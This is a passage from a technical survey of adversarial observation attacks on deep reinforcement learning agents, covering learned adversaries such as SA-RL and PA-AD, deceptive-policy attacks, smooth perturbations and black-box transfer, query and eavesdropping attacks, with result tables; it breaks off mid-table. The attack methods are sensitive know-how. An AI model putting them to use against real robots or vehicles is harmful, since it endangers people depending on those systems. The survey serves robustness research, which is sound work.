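Solving the Bellman equation instead, starting from V = 0 everywhere, gives the second state a value of min(3, −10) = −10 in the first round and the start a value of min(1, 0.9 × −10) = −9 in the second round. The optimal adversary does not attack at the start, so the victim goes right, and the adversary then attacks in the second state. This leaves the victim with −9, compared with 1 under the other attacker, although both alter one observation.

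The critic's score of 2.7 is correct only if nobody attacks the victim again, so it is wrong for an attacker who plans further attacks. Russo and Proutiere criticise the earlier gradient attacks for the same reason, calling them a first-order approximation of an optimal attack because they rely on the unperturbed policy's behaviour. Robust Sarsa has the same limitation, since its critic learns from a victim that is not under attack.

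An attacker can correct the critic by retraining it while the attack is running. In the example, the original critic already gives the −10 action the lowest value in the second state. A critic retrained under that attack would score going right as −9, so the next version of the attack would let the agent go right. Alternating between attacking and retraining is policy iteration, a standard method for solving decision problems.

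Russo and Proutiere derive a shortcut for the retraining. If the victim always responds to a given observation with the same action, the attacker's value for showing a false observation ŝ is the negative of the victim's Q-value, under attack, for the action that ŝ triggers. The attacker's critic can therefore score the victim's actions instead of every possible false observation. This makes learning much easier, because a Pong agent has six actions but an enormous number of possible screens. However, the attacker has to see which actions the victim takes.

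### When a coin toss beats the best policy

The victim has a harder problem than the attacker. Suppose a robot works in one of two rooms and never leaves. At each step, it earns a reward of 1 for pressing button 1 in room X or button 2 in room Y, and nothing for pressing the wrong button. With γ = 0.99, pressing the right button forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The obvious policy presses the correct button for the room that the robot sees, and earns 100 in either room. An attacker who can make each room look like the other reduces this to 0, because the robot then presses the wrong button every time. A robot that ignores what it sees and tosses a coin earns 50 on average in either room, with or without the attack, which is half the obvious policy's natural return.

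A robot that always presses button 1 is equally immune to the attack. It earns 100 in room X and 0 in room Y. To compare all the possibilities, let p be the probability that the robot presses button 1 when it sees room X, and q the same probability when it sees room Y. The attacker always shows whichever room makes the right button less likely, so the worst-case returns are

100 · min(p, q) in room X, and 100 · (1 − max(p, q)) in room Y

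These add up to 100 · (1 − |p − q|), which is never more than 100. An optimal policy, in the usual sense, must do at least as well as every other policy in every state. Here it would have to earn 100 in room X, to match the robot that always presses button 1, and 100 in room Y, to match the one that always presses button 2. No policy can do both, so this problem has no optimal policy.

This example simplifies the one Zhang and colleagues used to prove that an optimal stationary policy (one that has no memory and doesn't change over time) may not exist under the optimal adversary. In their example, the agent can move between three states, and the attacker can show any state as any other. The best ordinary policy is worth 100 from each state without an attack and 0 with one. Choosing at random is worth 50 from each. Of the eight deterministic policies, only the two that always take the same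 action earn anything under attack. One is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two, and the other is worth about 33 from each.

In an ordinary decision problem, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of "optimal" probably doesn't suit this setting, and suggest either using another definition or giving policies memory. For example, an operator who knows the probability of each starting state could compare policies by their average return.

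### When an attacker can compute the worst attack exactly

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the computation needed to find an optimal attack grows with the size of the problem. They divide each time step into four moments, at which an attacker might change the true state, the observation, the victim's action or the reward. An attacker who can only alter observations has no choices at the other three. The attacker's discount factor is the fourth root of the original discount factor γ, so the four moments together discount future rewards as much as one original step.

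The resulting decision problem is only polynomially larger than the original, so standard planning methods can find the optimal attack in polynomial time. If the attacker doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy, the amount of practice it needs to learn the attack also grows polynomially. If the attacker can also tamper with rewards, the result requires the rewards to take a limited number of values.

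The division into moments also helps in linear problems, where the probabilities are linear functions of a set of features. Russo and Proutiere, and Zhang and colleagues, wrote the attacker's problem so that a single transition multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's dynamics, which makes the transition quadratic even if both parts are linear. McMahan and colleagues put the victim's response and the environment's response into separate moments, so each transition stays linear. The attacker's problem then needs at most one more feature than the victim's policy or the environment, whichever has more.

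Polynomial growth helps only if the original problem is small, and its size here includes the number of possible states and observations. If the attacker can raise or lower each of the 7,056 pixels in a single Atari frame by one grey level or leave it unchanged, the minimum in the Bellman equation is taken over 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ false frames, a number with more than 3,300 digits. The result extends to victims with memory, but the size of the policy then grows in a similar way, because it is the length of a list with an entry for every history. A victim that remembers its last five observations, with ten possibilities for each, needs 100,000 entries.

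McMahan and colleagues computed exact attacks on a 10 by 10 grid. The victim has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a square of lava. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker can act only in areas at the top right and bottom left of the grid. Even so, the best observation attack lowers the score to −100, the penalty for entering lava five times.

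An attacker who could physically move the victim did less damage in the same areas, leaving it with a score of 0. McMahan and colleagues explain that a victim moved into lava leaves immediately because it can still see where it is, whereas a deceived victim walks into the lava by itself. Attacking the victim's actions did the most damage, reducing its score to −160.

McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence for the victim is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Without observation attacks, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time in many settings. Observation attacks make the problem harder because they hide the true state from the victim.

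### Learning the attack by practice

For anything much larger than a grid, the attacker has to approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Russo and Proutiere point out that the attacker has about as many actions as there are states, because each action is a false observation. DQN would need a separate output for each action, which is impossible for continuous measurements. They therefore used DDPG to train an attacker that outputs the numbers to add to the observation. A fixed final layer shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget. Changing the budget means adjusting only this layer, without retraining the attacker.

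They compared this learned attack with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, the strongest earlier method they found. The table shows the average share of discounted return that each victim lost under an l2 budget of 0.05. They tested the learned attack on the same victim they had trained it against.

| Task | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
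| Cart-pole | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | gained 0.4% | 17.9% |

The learned attack outperformed the other attacks in every comparison, though a loss of 10% to 18% is small compared with the collapse of an undefended Atari agent. Russo and Proutiere attribute the smaller losses with continuous actions to smoother policies. Some LunarLander measurements were also not normalised, which may have made the budget less effective there.

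How well a learned attack works can depend heavily on the victim. Russo and Proutiere report no real difference between attacking the victim used for practice and others trained on the same task. In the first row, however, the average loss falls from 49.9% to 28.5% when the results cover all three DQN victims instead of the one used for practice. The drop is smaller on LunarLander, from 17.9% to 11.8%, and almost zero on the other two tasks.

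For Pong, one experiment avoided the large set of actions by describing the screen with four numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball. At each step, the attacker could change one of these by one pixel in either direction, which gave it only eight possible edits, few enough for DQN to learn from. The victim began with the maximum score, and after 500 episodes of training the attacker had brought it close to the minimum. This method depends on knowing in advance which numbers matter, and they are much harder to identify in a street scene than in Pong.

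### Making robots run backwards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the same idea to larger simulated robots, using PPO to train the attacker. The adversary is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training repeats the following steps while the victim's weights stay frozen:

1. The adversary receives the true observation s and outputs a perturbation Δ, with one number for each measurement.
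2. The attacker adds Δ to s and clips the result to the budget, which gives ŝ.
3. The victim acts on ŝ. The environment returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′.
4. The attacker records s, Δ, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary to make high values of −r more likely.

Like the perturbation network of Tretschk and colleagues, the adversary learns from the later effects of its perturbations. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass to produce each perturbation, while MAD and Robust Sarsa have to run a search at every step.

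The table shows mean returns of undefended PPO agents over 50 episodes. The budgets are l∞ limits, and the last two columns include standard deviations.

| Task | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 |
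| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 219 |

The negative returns on Ant and HalfCheetah are a different kind of failure. These robots earn reward mainly by moving forwards. Robust Sarsa makes them stop, which leaves them with less than a tenth of their natural return. To push the return well below zero, the adversary has to make the robot do something actively wrong, and Zhang and colleagues show the robots moving backwards. A negative return alone wouldn't prove this, because the tasks also penalize effort. Moving backwards for a whole episode takes many coordinated actions, so the adversary is effectively steering the robot, although its only reward was the negative of the victim's.

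On Hopper and Walker2d, the learned adversary improved much less on Robust Sarsa. One likely reason is that these episodes end when the robot falls, after which the attacker can't lower the return any further. An attack that quickly topples the robot is therefore already close to the worst case. The budgets for Ant and HalfCheetah were also two to three times as large.

The returns are comparable only within a row, and the Walker2d figures can't be compared with those from 2020, which came from a different agent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by training 21 agents with each method and reporting results for the one with median robustness.

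### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues call their method the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because the guarantee applies only to an exact solution of the attacker's problem. A neural network trained with PPO finds an approximate solution, which may be weaker than the optimal attack.

They also trained undefended PPO agents with a recurrent memory, and gave the adversary a memory to match. On Walker2d, the learned adversary lowered such an agent's return from 2,785 to 1,523, but Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,259. The learned adversary therefore fell short of the worst possible attack by at least 264.

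The outcome of training an adversary depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each victim and reported the one that left the lowest return. They made only 30 attempts with Robust Sarsa. The extra attempts favor the learned adversary and could account for part of its lead on Walker2d, where returns varied widely between episodes. They are unlikely to explain gaps in return of more than 1,000 on Ant and HalfCheetah.

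Training that many adversaries is practical in a simulator but not on a physical robot. The HalfCheetah victim trained for 2 million steps. If an adversary needed the same number, a real robot making 20 decisions a second would have to run for 28 hours to train one adversary, and for almost four months to train 100. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which deals with attacks on actions, estimates the worst case without training an adversary, on the grounds that the extra samples and computation are quite expensive or unavailable in some applications.

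Like the Behaviour Imitation Attack, this method needs many practice episodes with the victim but no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker must also read the true state and know the rewards. A designer testing a robot in simulation can meet these requirements easily, but an outsider would probably need a copy of the victim to practise on.

Gradients still help an attacker who has them. Russo and Proutiere used the victim's gradient to guide some of the adversary's exploration during training on Mountain Car, where the victim scored −103 without an attack. A gradient attack with no learning lowered the score to −135, an adversary that learned by exploring at random lowered it to −163, and one that explored partly with the gradient lowered it to −174. They warn that the gain from using the gradient this way depends heavily on the settings.

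The method also becomes harder to train as observations grow, because the adversary needs one output for every number it can change. It needs 17 outputs for HalfCheetah, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for a stack of Atari frames. In 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* warned that training an adversary directly may become intractable when the state space is large, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still names Atari as a difficult case for Zhang and colleagues' approach.

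## How does a learned attack cope with image inputs?

The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which later papers call SA-RL, has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step to attack an Atari agent, while the agent chooses among at most 18 actions. The adversary also has little to learn from early in training, because it starts by trying random outputs. Random noise on a screen has almost no effect on the victim, so the rewards hardly vary.

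PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, learns which actions the attacker should induce and uses a gradient method to compute the pixel changes. In the same year, Qiaoben and colleagues proposed a two-stage attack with a similar division.

### Choosing actions instead of pixels

The victim affects the game only through its actions. If two false screens produce the same action probabilities, they are equally useful to the attacker, who can therefore search over action probabilities instead of screens. PA-AD has two parts. The "director" is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. The "actor" is a gradient search that learns nothing, and is unrelated to the actor in actor-critic methods. One step runs as follows:

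1. The director receives the true state s and outputs a direction d, with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. In a game with the moves up, stay and down, (−1, 0, 1) means "less up, more down".
2. The actor searches the permitted set B(s) for the false observation ŝ that moves the victim's action probabilities as far as possible in direction d.
3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment returns the reward r and the next state.
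4. The director stores s, d, −r and the next state, and updates its policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If π(s) is the list of action probabilities in state s, the actor should maximise ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ while keeping the change exactly in direction d. That condition is hard to enforce, so in practice the actor maximises

‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ + λ cos(π(ŝ) − π(s), d)

The cosine is 1 when the change points along d and −1 when it points the opposite way. The weight λ is normally 1, and values from 0.2 to 5 gave similar results in tests on two Atari games and two robots.

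If the victim always plays its top-ranked action, the director chooses a target action a. The actor then maximises the margin between a and the highest-ranked other action, π(a | ŝ) − max π(b | ŝ), where b ranges over all actions except a. For a robot, the director outputs target motor commands, and the actor brings the victim's commands as close to them as the budget allows.

### What the guarantee requires

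*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that splitting the attack between a director and an actor does not weaken it in principle. For any fixed victim and any budget, an optimal director working with an exact actor produces the strongest possible attack.

The proof must show why the actor can always push as far as possible. If the attacker changes the action probabilities in one state along a straight line, the victim's return never switches between rising and falling, so stopping partway is never better than going to one of the ends. The director therefore only has to choose the direction.

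The guarantee assumes that the victim's action probabilities depend only on the current observation, that the director finds the best policy for its problem, and that the actor finds the best observation for each direction. The cosine version has no such guarantee, even with a perfect optimiser.

The two attacks differ in these ways:

| | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at each step, Atari | 28,224 numbers | one of at most 18 actions, or a direction with at most 17 free numbers |
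| Choice at each step, Ant robot | 111 numbers | 8 motor commands |
| Victim's weights | not needed | needed by the actor |
| Work per step after training | one forward pass | one forward pass and a gradient search |

PA-AD reduces only the director's action space, and the director still takes the full image as input. Both attacks also need training episodes in which the attacker has access to the true state and the victim's reward.

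### Results on Atari

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares the attacks on DQN and A2C victims (A2C is a version of A3C whose parallel copies update together). PA-AD and SA-RL each trained for 5 million frames against DQN and 10 million against A2C. The table gives selected mean returns over 1,000 episodes, with l∞ budgets. "Best gradient attack" is the strongest of four methods that don't train an adversary.

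| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Best gradient attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |

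PA-AD reduced the victim's return the most in all 13 pairings of victim and game, although its lead was negligible in some, such as DQN on Seaquest. SA-RL did about as little damage as random noise in every pairing. It might have improved with more training, but it had already trained for 5 to 10 million frames, about as long as the victims.

PA-AD's actor and Huang and colleagues' attack both take a single FGSM step, but they differ in which action they push the victim towards. Huang and colleagues' attack left the RoadRunner agent with 17,012 points, while PA-AD left it with 0, so PA-AD's advantage over gradient attacks doesn't come from a better optimiser.

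No DQN budget exceeds about a quarter of a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase these perturbations, as it would the smallest ones of Huang and colleagues.

### Results on simulated robots

Observations are much smaller in MuJoCo tasks, so PA-AD offers less benefit there. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares the best of 50 trained PA-AD adversaries with the returns that SA-RL had achieved. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on other undefended agents at the same budgets. The figures are comparable only within each pair of PA-AD and SA-RL results.

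| Task | ε | 2021: SA-RL / PA-AD | 2025: SA-RL / PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 636 / 160 | 79 / 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,086 / 804 | 719 / 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −660 / −356 | −213 / −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −872 / −2,580 | −1,398 / −3,107 |

PA-AD was much stronger than SA-RL on Ant in both papers, which fits the argument about search spaces, since Ant has by far the largest observation. But HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17 measurements and 6 motor commands, and SA-RL was stronger on one while PA-AD was stronger on the other. On Hopper, the two papers disagreed about which attack was stronger. Agents that Li and colleagues had trained to resist attacks earned lower returns under SA-RL than under PA-AD on all four tasks, though only slightly lower on Ant. A designer who wants to know the worst case should therefore run both attacks.

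PA-AD is easier to train than SA-RL. A 2021 study tested 216 combinations of settings for each attack on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL run lowered the agent's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About a fifth of the PA-AD runs brought it below 2,000. Training on Ant took 3.8 hours with PA-AD and 4.9 with SA-RL.

PA-AD is easier to train partly because it always uses its full perturbation budget, so even an untrained director does some damage. Even in Mountain Car, which has only two input numbers, PA-AD lowered the agent's return to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200, while SA-RL lowered it to −128.

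### Finding a harmful policy first

The two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues separates the planning from the victim completely. In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary agent in the same environment with the reward reversed. The result is a "deceptive policy", π⁻, which plays as badly as possible. In the second stage, the attacker uses FGSM or PGD at each step to find the observation ŝ that minimises

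D_KL(π(· | ŝ) ‖ π⁻(· | s))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action probabilities under attack and those of the deceptive policy in the true state. The method resembles CopyCAT, with the worst player as the policy to copy. The first stage needs no access to the victim, so one deceptive policy could be used against many agents for the same game, but the second stage needs the victim's weights. The first stage took 1 million steps on Atari, compared with 10 million for the DQN victims.

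Critic attacks value each action as if nobody will attack the victim again, whereas the two-stage attack values it as if the victim will play as badly as possible from then on.

In the two-move game used earlier, the critic attack forces the victim left, for a return of 1. The deceptive policy goes right and one step later takes the action with a reward of −10. Discounted by γ = 0.9, this gives a return of −9, the true worst case. But if no permitted observation makes the victim take that action, the deceptive policy still goes right, the victim collects its usual reward of 3, and the attack achieves nothing. PA-AD's director would learn from practice that this route doesn't work.

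Qiaoben and colleagues prove a bound on the victim's return under their attack, R(π_h):

R(π_h) ≤ R(π⁻) + α̂ + Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)²

Here R(π⁻) is the lowest possible return, and α̂ is the gap between it and the return of the attacker's deceptive policy. β₀ is the largest divergence between the victim and the deceptive policy in any state, and β₁ is the largest relative difference in any action's probability. C measures how much better or worse the victim's choice under attack can be than the deceptive policy's choice. For γ = 0.99, the last term is 19,800 × C√(β₀/2), so the bound is informative only if the victim imitates the deceptive policy almost exactly, even in states it never visits.

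### Why a targeted attack can do more harm

An untargeted attack pushes the victim away from its usual action without choosing what it does instead. Qiaoben and colleagues argue that targeted attacks can reach every outcome that untargeted ones can. The victim's behavior under an untargeted attack is itself a policy, so a targeted attacker could choose that policy as the target. In their grid worlds, some outcomes can be reached only by targeted attacks.

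The argument assumes a suitable budget and a free choice of target policy, and the proof removes the limits on both. At a small budget, the targeted optimiser may fail to reach its target. The argument also concerns the best available target, and an attacker can easily choose a worse one. In the paper's own MuJoCo tests, the targeted Robust Sarsa attack left Hopper with a reward of 2,808 and Walker2d with 1,299, while the untargeted MAD attack left them with 1,869 and 902.

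The two-stage attack did better than both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, except on HalfCheetah, where SA-RL lowered the return further. It lowered returns to 112 on Hopper, −30 on Walker2d, −315 on HalfCheetah and −841 on Ant, compared with 637, 880, −658 and −493 for SA-RL. The Robust Sarsa results may be unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues had lowered the Hopper return to 794 with the same attack at nearly the same perturbation budget. The budget on Walker2d was also 0.15, three times the usual one.

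PA-AD and the two-stage attack appear to have targeted the same published Ant agent at the same budget of 0.15. The agent's return under PA-AD was −2,580, far below its −841 under the two-stage attack. One possible reason is that the deceptive policy selects movements that perturbations within the budget cannot induce.

### When the inner search fails

Both methods depend on gradient search to find the right observation. The next table shows how much the search matters for the two-stage attack on DQN. The budgets are l2 limits, apparently on Huang and colleagues' scale, and each figure is a mean over only five episodes.

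| Game | ε | No attack | Best other attack | Two-stage, FGSM | Two-stage, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 158 | 194 | 14 |
| Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 0.012 | 509 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 134 | 308 | 7 |

On BeamRider, the two-stage attack was weaker than an ordinary critic attack when it used FGSM, but almost as damaging as possible when it used ten-step PGD. More steps didn't always help. In Qbert, an A2C agent scored 47 points under the FGSM version and 301 under the PGD version. Qiaoben and colleagues didn't compare their method with a learned adversary on Atari, so its strength relative to PA-AD on images is unclear.

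A failed search harms PA-AD less, because the director receives the resulting reward and can learn to avoid directions that the actor can't produce. But if a suitable observation exists and the actor never finds it, the director won't learn to use it. The single FGSM step is also too weak against some victims, so PA-AD uses 30 steps of PGD against Atari agents with robust training.

### Victims with memory

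PA-AD treats two false observations as equivalent if they produce the same action probabilities. This fails for a victim with recurrent memory, because the two observations may produce the same action probabilities now but leave the memory in different states, which may lead to different actions later. An attacker that considers only the current action can't plan for this, so the optimality proof no longer applies.

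PA-AD can still work against recurrent agents. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, it lowered the returns of recurrent PPO agents further than SA-RL did on all four robots. The Ant agent scored 5,359 without an attack, 3,765 under SA-RL and 220 under PA-AD. However, these agents had trained against SA-RL, which probably explains some of the difference.

Frame stacking causes a related problem because each Atari screen appears in four successive inputs. PA-AD seems to compute a new perturbation for the whole stack at every step, so the same screen can be perturbed differently in each input. An attacker who alters the images before the agent stacks them could not do this.

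### Perturbations that change smoothly over time

A budget on each observation lets the perturbation jump from one extreme to the other between steps. Many real disturbances don't behave like this. Wind that blows from the south-east will probably still do so a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy both

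‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

ε̄ is usually set to ε/5, so the perturbation to a measurement takes at least ten steps to go from +ε to −ε. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, it has no effect. With a smaller ε̄, the attacker has to plan with its previous perturbation in mind, because that determines which perturbations it may use next.

A smoothness limit can't make the best possible attack stronger, since every smooth attack is also allowed without the limit, but it can make a learned attack stronger by leaving fewer options to search. Liang and colleagues trained a smooth version of PA-AD against WocaR-PPO, an agent designed to withstand worst-case attacks. The attack did well with ε̄ at 0.02 and became weaker as they loosened the limit, so training with looser limits had failed to find stronger attacks that were allowed. They suggest that a robot has more trouble balancing against a steady push in one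 direction than against pushes that alternate. They tested only on MuJoCo measurements and left image inputs to future work.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply the idea to agents with safety limits, but let the attack intensify over time. Their limit on the change grows at each step by a fraction α of the size of the last perturbation:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

This limit eventually stops mattering unless something resets it. With ε = 0.05, α = 0.1, a starting limit of 0.01 and an attacker who always uses the full budget, the limit reaches 2ε after 18 steps, and the perturbation can then change as freely as in an ordinary attack.

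## What can an attacker do without access to the network?

The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it needs many practice episodes against the victim. An outsider may have only a copy of the game, a device that answers queries, an open radio link or a few recordings of the task. In most of these cases, the attacker trains a separate network, computes a perturbation from its gradients, and adds it to the victim's observations. The attack depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also misleads another.

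The attacker's network doesn't have to match the victim's closely, as the earlier linear example shows. In that example, the victim's own gradient signs shift its score by 0.28, and random signs shift it by about 0.0017. If the attacker's network gives the right sign for only 60% of the inputs, the wrong 40% cancel most of the effect, but the score still shifts by 0.056. That is a fifth of the white-box effect and 34 times the effect of random signs.

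### Training a substitute in the same environment

Huang and colleagues tested two attackers who could train their own agents on the victim's game. The first used a policy that differed from the victim only in its random starting weights. The second used a policy trained with a different algorithm. Both attackers needed a full training run but no data from the victim.

The attack was strongest when it used the victim's own gradients, weaker when it used those of another policy trained with the same algorithm, and weakest when that policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even the weakest of these attacks significantly lowered returns in most games, especially at larger budgets. Under the l1 budget, for most pairings of game and algorithm, perturbations transferred across algorithms were nearly as effective as those made with full access to the victim. One likely reason is that an l1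 perturbation can draw a false object, such as a second ball, that any agent that has learned the game may react to.

All the policies shared one architecture, so even the second attacker had an advantage. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, ran an easier test. They computed perturbations for 100 Pong observations on one DQN, then fed the perturbed observations to a second DQN with a similar architecture that had learned from the same recorded experience. More than 70% also affected the second network. On the first network, one of their two methods had succeeded every time. These figures count affected decisions, not lost points. Their main attack uses the transfer to corrupt an agent that is still learning.

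### Copying or querying the victim

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can submit inputs to the victim agent and read its outputs. They suggest that consumer products containing deep reinforcement learning agents make this access more realistic.

One is to train a copy. The attacker records the victim's Q-values q for many observations and trains a network with outputs q̂ to minimise the sum of

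D_KL(softmax(q/τ) ‖ softmax(q̂))

Each of the victim's answers contains a value for every action, so it reveals more than the chosen action alone would. A lower temperature τ puts more weight on the victim's highest-valued action. The attacker then runs FGSM on the copy of the victim.

The other way is to estimate the gradient directly. The attacker raises and lowers one pixel by a small amount δ and compares the victim's loss L in the two cases:

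∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for one image of 84 by 84 pixels. It also needs numerical outputs, because a small change to one pixel rarely changes the chosen action.

Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by assuming that influential pixels lie close together. They test some random pixels, keep those with a gradient above a threshold, test their neighbours, and repeat. On the driving simulator TORCS, this took about 1,230 queries per image with 10 rounds and about 5,900 to 6,100 with 100 rounds, and did similar damage to the full estimate. If θ is the threshold, d the number of pixels and S the number whose gradient is at least θ, the total error is at most

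S·Cδ² + (d − S)θ

for some constant C, provided that the search finds all S influential pixels. The first term comes from the pixels it measures and the second from those it skips.

In TORCS, both the copy and the full gradient estimate lowered the driver's reward more than perturbations from an independently trained substitute did, even when the copy had a different architecture from the victim. Information about the particular victim therefore made the attack more effective. But Xiao and colleagues class the query attack as too slow to run live. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second would have to answer at least 18,000 extra queries per second.

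### Listening to some of the signals

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove both the queries and the training environment. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which returns the driving commands. The attacker can intercept and alter the images, and may overhear the actions, the rewards, both or neither. With whatever is available, the attacker trains a "proxy" on a task related to the victim's:

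| Overheard besides the images | The proxy learns to predict | Damage compared with a substitute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the next image | generally less, but about equal in Breakout |
| Rewards | the return from this point on | similar, but usually at a larger ε |
| Actions | the victim's next action | about equal |

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. In their comparison, a substitute agent trained in the victim's environment represents the strongest attack. They did not compare the proxies with a white-box attack on the same victims, so it is unknown how much effectiveness an attack loses without access to the weights.

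The first row is the most surprising, because the proxy outputs an image and the attacker knows neither the victim's actions nor its goal. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a proxy only needs to be sensitive to the input in a similar way to the victim, and doesn't need the same decision boundaries. To predict the next Pong frame, for example, a network has to track the ball and the paddles, which also matter to the player. They suggest that Breakout suits this proxy because its next frame is exactly predictable, so the paddle's movement reveals the victim's action. In Seaquest, other moving objects obscure this information.

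An attacker who can only eavesdrop needs time to collect enough observations to train a proxy. Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 observations, trained the proxy on it for 30 passes, and repeated this with new observations for up to 2.5 million training iterations in total. If an iteration is one batch of 64, the proxy needed about 5.3 million observations, or four days of play at 15 decisions a second.

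An iterative attack with momentum was no better than a single gradient step, perhaps because the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy. An attacker who observes both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. One proxy predicts the next image for each possible action, another estimates the value of each predicted image, and the attacker attacks when these values differ widely. This did more damage than random timing but less than using a substitute agent to choose the timing.

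### Is a transferred attack better than random noise?

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019), the attacker has 500 recorded episodes of the victim's play but doesn't know the victim's architecture, training algorithm or training environment. The attacker uses a sequence model, similar to those used for translation, to predict the victim's future actions from recent observations and actions. On DQN victims, the model predicted the next action correctly 97% of the time in Pong, 93% in cart-pole and 86% in Space Invaders. For the next ten actions, accuracy was 97%, 83% and 82%, respectively.

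In cart-pole, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on these accurate copies changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same l2 size did. But across the three games, they lowered the score only marginally more than noise did, if at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers should use random noise as the baseline for such attacks.

They suspect that the copy fails once the attack begins to work. It has learned only from states the victim visits in normal play, so it predicts badly when the victim gets into trouble. Its training data also has no examples of the victim taking the actions that lead to disaster, so the copy offers little guidance about which wrong action to induce.

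Zhao and colleagues extend their criticism to earlier attacks, but their experiments don't justify extending it to white-box attacks. Kos and Song's FGSM attack, which used the victim's own gradients, succeeded at budgets roughly a tenth of the noise level that the same agent could withstand. Agents also differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise. Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent failed under noise with an l2 norm of 0.8, about 2.4 grey levels per pixel, while Kos and Song's Pong agent played normally under slightly stronger noise per pixel.

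Ordinary agents lost much of their score to small amounts of random noise, so they might have failed under attack whatever the pattern of the perturbation. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore attacked only agents that had trained with random noise. These agents still failed when the perturbations came from a proxy, which is better evidence that the pattern mattered.

Zhao and colleagues also used their model for what they call a time-bomb attack, in which the attacker perturbs one observation to change the victim's action a set number of steps later. The delay could, for example, give the attacker time to get away from a truck before it crashes. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for all agents and games, but only at perturbation budgets above 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large could make the frame look nothing like the original.

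### Using recordings of safe behaviour

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* asks whether an attacker could make a robot break its safety rules without knowing the rules or the robot's network. It compares the information that different attacks need:

| Attack | Victim's gradients | Victim's critics | Queries to the victim | Recordings | Practice in the task |
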